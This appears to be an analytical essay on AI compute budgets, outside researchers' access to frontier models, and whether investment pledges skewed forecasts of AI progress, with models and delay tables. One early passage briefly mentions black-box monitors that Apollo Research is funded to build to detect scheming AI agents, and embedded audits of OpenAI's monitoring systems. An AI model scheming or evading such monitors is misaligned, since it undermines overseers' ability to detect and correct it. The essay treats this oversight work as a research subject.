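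Even if Redwood spent its whole $36 million on renting chips, it could get only about 2,050 H100s for a year. That is 0.1% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, and far too little to repeat a frontier company's training run. A researcher who wants to know whether a problem gets worse in the largest models therefore usually has to work at a frontier company or borrow its compute. Inside the companies, compute can be the tightest limit on safety research, as it was for the Superalignment team. The OpenAI Foundation plans to supply "AI resources" to its safety grantees, and according to the job notice, the new grantmaker will help them "absorb it productively". The Foundation apparently expects that some groups won't have enough staff to use what they get.

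### Access to the models

Outside evaluators also need a company's permission to examine its models, which a grant cannot provide. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said he would give outside researchers "employee level" access to evaluate safety. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI named the groups in its pilot as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* says the groups will assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They will work in a secure area on OpenAI's premises, under rules for settling disputes and publishing results.

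Two days later, Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. OpenAI has legitimate reasons for some limits, since a visitor with an employee's full access could leak trade secrets or even a model, but it is also setting the conditions for its own assessment.

Limited access to AI models affects which research gets done. One Frontier Model Forum grant pays Apollo Research to build "black box" monitors, which look for signs of scheming in an AI agent's behavior without examining the model's internal workings. These monitors are useful partly because outsiders can build them. Studying the internal workings requires the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and only the developer can provide those for the strongest closed models.

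## How investment figures enter forecasts of AI progress

Governments, investors and safety researchers plan around forecasts of AI progress, and most forecasters don't use announced investment sums in their calculations. Forecasts based on compute mostly start from chip production, past trends or a company's internal spending plans. Inflated pledges are therefore unlikely to have made most forecasts too optimistic, though this is a common complaint. Over the past two years, forecasters have also underestimated AI more often than they have overestimated it.

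### What forecasters use as inputs

In AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario by the research group AI Futures Project, AI systems take over AI research within three years. Its compute figures come from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), which bases them on what factories could produce. Dean expected chips to become 1.35 times as efficient each year and the total area of AI chips produced to grow 1.65-fold, limited by the supply of fast memory and by advanced packaging, the step that joins memory to processors. Together, these would increase the world's AI computing power about 2.25-fold a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 100 million at the end of 2027.

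Dean used announced spending only to estimate how the chips made in 2025 were divided among their owners. Google, Amazon and Meta later spent more than they had announced, but errors in the spending figures change the estimated shares without affecting the world total.

The scenario's dates came partly from a different kind of evidence, the time horizons measured by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. A time horizon is the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. One of AI 2027's two methods simply extended METR's trend, according to the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. The group's newer model estimates how much effective compute (compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) an AI would need to automate coding. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland,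 Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two other ways to set that threshold: how much AI speeds up software engineers, and AI companies' revenue. Like investment, revenue is measured in money, but customers have already agreed to pay it.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses investment as a direct input and projects more than 200 models trained with over 10^26 operations by 2030. Epoch AI infers chip supply from the revenue that the chip manufacturer TSMC earns from each generation of wafers.

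Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* makes the clearest use of pledges. It adds up existing and announced data centres, assumes that developers will build most of them, and predicts that Europe's capacity will grow from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. If developers completed only a third of that growth, Europe would have about 8 gigawatts, or 2% of the world's AI compute instead of nearly 6%. The world total of about 370 gigawatts would stay the same, because it comes from estimates of chip production and the chips would go elsewhere.

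That world total is lower than the 435 gigawatts that AI 2027 originally forecast for 2030. An earlier draft of Europe 2031's page puts the revised AI 2027 forecast at 300 gigawatts. The reason for this cut, the largest known to the forecast, is a shortage of the lithography machines that print advanced chips, not broken pledges.

Only one of the main forecasts, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025), relies heavily on a company's plans for future spending. It uses OpenAI's projection to estimate when AI will be able to complete longer tasks.

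| Forecast | What it predicts | Main inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Dean | World AI compute to 2027 | Packaging and memory production |
| AI Futures Project's newer model | Automation of coding | Effective compute, with thresholds from time horizon, coding speed or revenue |
| Epoch AI | Number of very large models to 2030 | Investment and how developers distribute compute |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Past trends and OpenAI's spending projection |
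| Europe 2031, world total | AI compute to 2031 | Chip production |
| Europe 2031, European share | AI compute to 2031 | Existing and announced data centres |

Other papers cite investment as a sign of what companies believe. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) cites announcements of "hundreds of billions of dollars" as evidence that developers expect compute to stay important, but it doesn't use the sum to forecast a date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt et al., 2026) treats capital investment as a useful predictor because investors have something to lose. That is a good reason to count Alphabet's chip orders, but a company that announces a pledge risks little until it signs a contract.

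### From compute to time horizon

Whitfill and colleagues start from two trends. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. OpenAI's research and development compute also grew exponentially, and the two lines are nearly parallel on a logarithmic chart.

Two assumptions connect them. A model's time horizon, Y, depends on its training compute, C, multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, A. Algorithms improve through experiments, which need compute of their own, E:

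Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much additional experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. The main result then takes three steps, in which all growth rates are logarithmic:

1. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. If algorithms improved faster than that, new ideas would become too hard to find to keep up the pace, and if they improved more slowly, the growing number of experiments would speed them up.
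2. The growth rate of Y is γ times the combined growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%.
3. If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total.

Together, these give:

growth of time horizon = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Compute and the time horizon both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so the multiplier between their growth rates must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon, so the time horizon doubles every 14 months instead of every 7.

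Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. A single slope fitted the 30 data points well, with an R² of 0.91, or 0.95 after an adjustment for inefficient training. That slope gives a γ of about 0.45, so ten times the training compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long. With an earlier estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, the multiplier is 0.89, close to the value of 1 that the two parallel lines imply.

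This support is weaker than the good fit suggests. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and the curve flattens somewhat for the largest models. Any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years will also look proportional, so the historical trends can't show that compute caused the longer time horizons, and that claim depends on the two assumptions instead.

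Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending through 2030, as The Information reported it in September 2025. They assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at its past rate, and that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029–30 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its old pace until around 2028 and then slows. AI would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 as the old trend implies. For 80% reliability on these tasks, the delay is seven years.

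The delay is longer at 80% reliability than at 50% because models reach a given time horizon later, so more of the remaining progress falls in the years of slow growth. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays would be longer, with week-long tasks at 50% reliability coming seven years late instead of two.

Adding human researchers to the model makes little difference. If compute growth halved while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year, time horizon growth would fall by about 45% instead of 50%. The model's larger omission is research done by AI. Whitfill and colleagues assume there is no "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips, and they say their model holds only until one begins.

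### What has happened since

OpenAI has since changed its planned spending on compute to 2030, to a total of $600 billion in February 2026 and $856 billion in July. Reaching these totals would require spending to grow 45–64% a year. If each dollar also buys 30% more compute every year and research's share stays the same, compute would grow 1.9- to 2.1-fold a year. With a multiplier of 1, the time horizon would then double every 11 to 13 months, which is markedly slower than the old trend even with the larger budget.

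So far, measured time horizons have grown faster than the old trend. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) estimated the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The 80% time horizon reached three hours that month, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Faster growth in compute explains only part of this. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*. In the model, that growth gives a doubling time of six months.

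The projected slowdown isn't due until about 2028, so the measurements don't refute it, but they do change the size of the delay. An 80% time horizon of three hours has to double 5.8 times to reach a working month of 167 hours. At 4.5 months per doubling, that would happen in mid-2028, before the slowdown had much effect, and most of the seven-year delay would disappear. At seven months per doubling, it would happen in autumn 2029, and at 11 to 13 months, in 2031 or 2032.

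The model's omission of AI researchers has also become more important. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, reported in November that METR had estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic is already somewhat outside the conditions under which the model holds.

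In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) offers another explanation, that Anthropic has been running many more experiments. This would fit the model better, since the model already includes experimental compute, but the long-run effect is probably too small. With λ/β at 0.95, experimental compute would have to grow almost 40-fold a year, instead of 3.3-fold, to double the growth of the time horizon. A sudden increase in experiments has a larger effect at first, before new ideas become harder to find, so it could explain a temporary acceleration.

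### How long a delay a shortfall causes

A simple formula shows how much a missed pledge could matter. Suppose a forecaster expects compute to grow by a factor g each year, but only a fraction f of the expected amount is there on any given date. Compute then reaches each level d years late, where:

f × g^d = 1, so d = ln(1/f) ÷ ln(g)

If compute grows threefold a year and half of it is missing, the delay is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or about 0.6 years. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the time horizon is eventually delayed by the same amount, whatever the multiplier.

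| Share of expected compute that arrives | Delay if compute grows 2.5-fold a year | 3-fold | 4-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.4 months | 1.2 months | 0.9 months |
| 75% | 4 months | 3 months | 2.5 months |
| 50% | 9 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| 30% | 16 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 10% | 30 months | 25 months | 20 months |

If compute grows threefold a year and Stargate has 10–25% less capacity than planned at the end of 2028, OpenAI would be only one to three months behind schedule, even if it had no other compute.

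The fraction f is a share of all the compute a forecaster expects, including chips already running, so it is usually higher than the conversion rate of new pledges. Suppose a company has 1 million H100-equivalents and expects 3 million a year later. If only half of the 2 million new ones arrive, it has 2 million, or 67% of what it expected, and the delay is about four months instead of the eight that an f of 50% would give.

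Delays in opening data centres can also look much worse than they are. If compute grew threefold a year and every new data centre opened six months late, 42% of the expected compute would be missing on any given date, even though the delay never exceeded six months. Much of the 2026 dispute over American data centres was about shortfalls of this kind.

A lasting fall in compute growth matters more, because the delay it causes keeps increasing. If compute doubles each year instead of tripling, a milestone that needs ten times today's compute comes 1.2 years late, and one that needs a thousand times today's compute comes 3.7 years late. This is why Whitfill and colleagues found delays of several years, even though OpenAI's projection has compute rising every year. A sign that spending will grow more slowly after 2028 is therefore more important to a forecaster than news that a particular site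 is half finished.

### Taking a larger share of existing chips

The companies that train the best models can partly offset a chip shortage by taking chips from other users. At the end of 2025, five frontier developers together used less than half of the world's operational AI compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20%. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other AI work, according to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*.

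If the world ended up with half the AI compute a forecaster had expected, a developer that was to have 15% of the larger total could still get the same number of chips by taking 30% of the smaller one. It would have to outbid other customers, and the price of renting a chip had already risen about 30% by May 2026. It would be harder for all five developers to do this at once, because if they had expected to use just under half of the world's compute together, they would need nearly all of the smaller total.

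Reallocation of compute to the leading company was already a large part of AI 2027's forecast. Dean expected that company's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, with the world total growing 2.25-fold and the company's share growing 1.5-fold. In logarithmic terms, the increase in share accounted for a third of the company's growth.

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their share of the world's compute for only so long. If they together had 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would have 40% after about two and a half years and 80% within five. If the world total grew only 2.5-fold a year, they would reach 80% in about three years. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as chip production. For the two companies to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending each year, starting from perhaps $1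 trillion in 2027.

Missed pledges may therefore slow the leading developers only a little now, but more around 2029 or 2030. Any shortage of computing power will probably first affect users the leading developers outbid, including university researchers and small companies.

### Did forecasters expect too much?

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Superforecasters, who have strong records in predicting world events, and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, by a small margin.

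Todd's own forecasts show how large the errors could be. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem on the flow of fluids.

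Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and had argued in early 2025 that very capable AI might arrive by 2030, so the review isn't a neutral sample. Forecasters also did well on some questions, such as expecting AI to have little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reported more mixed results from another survey, of 421 people who were mostly early in their careers and tended to expect fast progress. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. But they underestimated the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025, expecting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

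Some forecasters moved their dates later in 2025, but they cited the progress of AI models rather than missing data centres, so the revisions are not clear evidence that hype had misled them. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) attributes the change to the lack of unusually fast progress that year. In February 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, which the group later revised to about 75%. Like Whitfill and colleagues, the group also expected growth in training compute to slow.

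The forecasts soon changed direction. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, moved his median date for an AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of METR's new measurements and the quality of recent models. By November, Lifland and colleagues expected that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers some time in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slowed down.

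*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes other forecasters who also moved to earlier dates that month, as well as many sceptics. Tadepalli argues that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research and don't show that such systems would soon beat experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect. The forecasters could be expecting too much, but neither side's argument depends on investment pledges.

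### Errors about money, compute and capability

Forecasters underestimated both AI spending and revenue. If pledges had inflated their forecasts, the largest overestimates should have been in these two figures, because pledges are sums of money.

| Type | What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
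| Money | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |
| Money | World spending on AI data centres in 2026 (Dean) | $600 billion | About $1 trillion of AI investment, on Goldman Sachs' estimate |
| Compute | World AI compute, end of 2025 (Dean) | 18 million H100-equivalents | About 20 million sold, 16 million running |
| Capability | SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, end of 2025 | 88% | 81% |
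| Capability | Cybench, a hacking test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| Capability | FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September |
| Capability | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours | 3 hours by April |

Dean's compute forecast for 2025 was close, whether compared with chips sold or chips running. The spending forecast for 2026 was much further off, although Goldman's total covers more than data centres. Prices explain part of the difference between the two errors. Creative Strategies' *In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* reports that the firm's own forecasts had modelled chip output fully but underestimated how much suppliers would raise prices.

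The price increases could still mislead a forecaster who converts dollars into compute. Dean expected a total cost of $20,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, so someone who used that price and correctly predicted $1 trillion of investment that year would have forecast 50 million new H100-equivalents. If the world's stock passes 50 million at the end of 2026, as recent growth suggests, only about 30 million of those will be new. Forecasts that start from chip production avoid this error.

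Estimating capability from compute adds another source of error, because companies also use chips to serve customers. S&P Global (2026) expects revenue from infrastructure for running models to overtake revenue from infrastructure for training them in 2027. A forecaster could be right about total compute and still overestimate how much of it goes into better models. However, better algorithms can raise capability without extra chips.

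Most of the benchmark forecasts were too low, and so were the revenue forecasts, so if pledges raised the forecasts, they did so by less than other errors lowered them. Pledges may still have had some influence, since a forecaster could have believed an inflated investment figure but underestimated algorithmic progress by more. Pledges are more likely to have misled people about where data centres will be and when particular sites will open, as in Europe 2031's regional shares.
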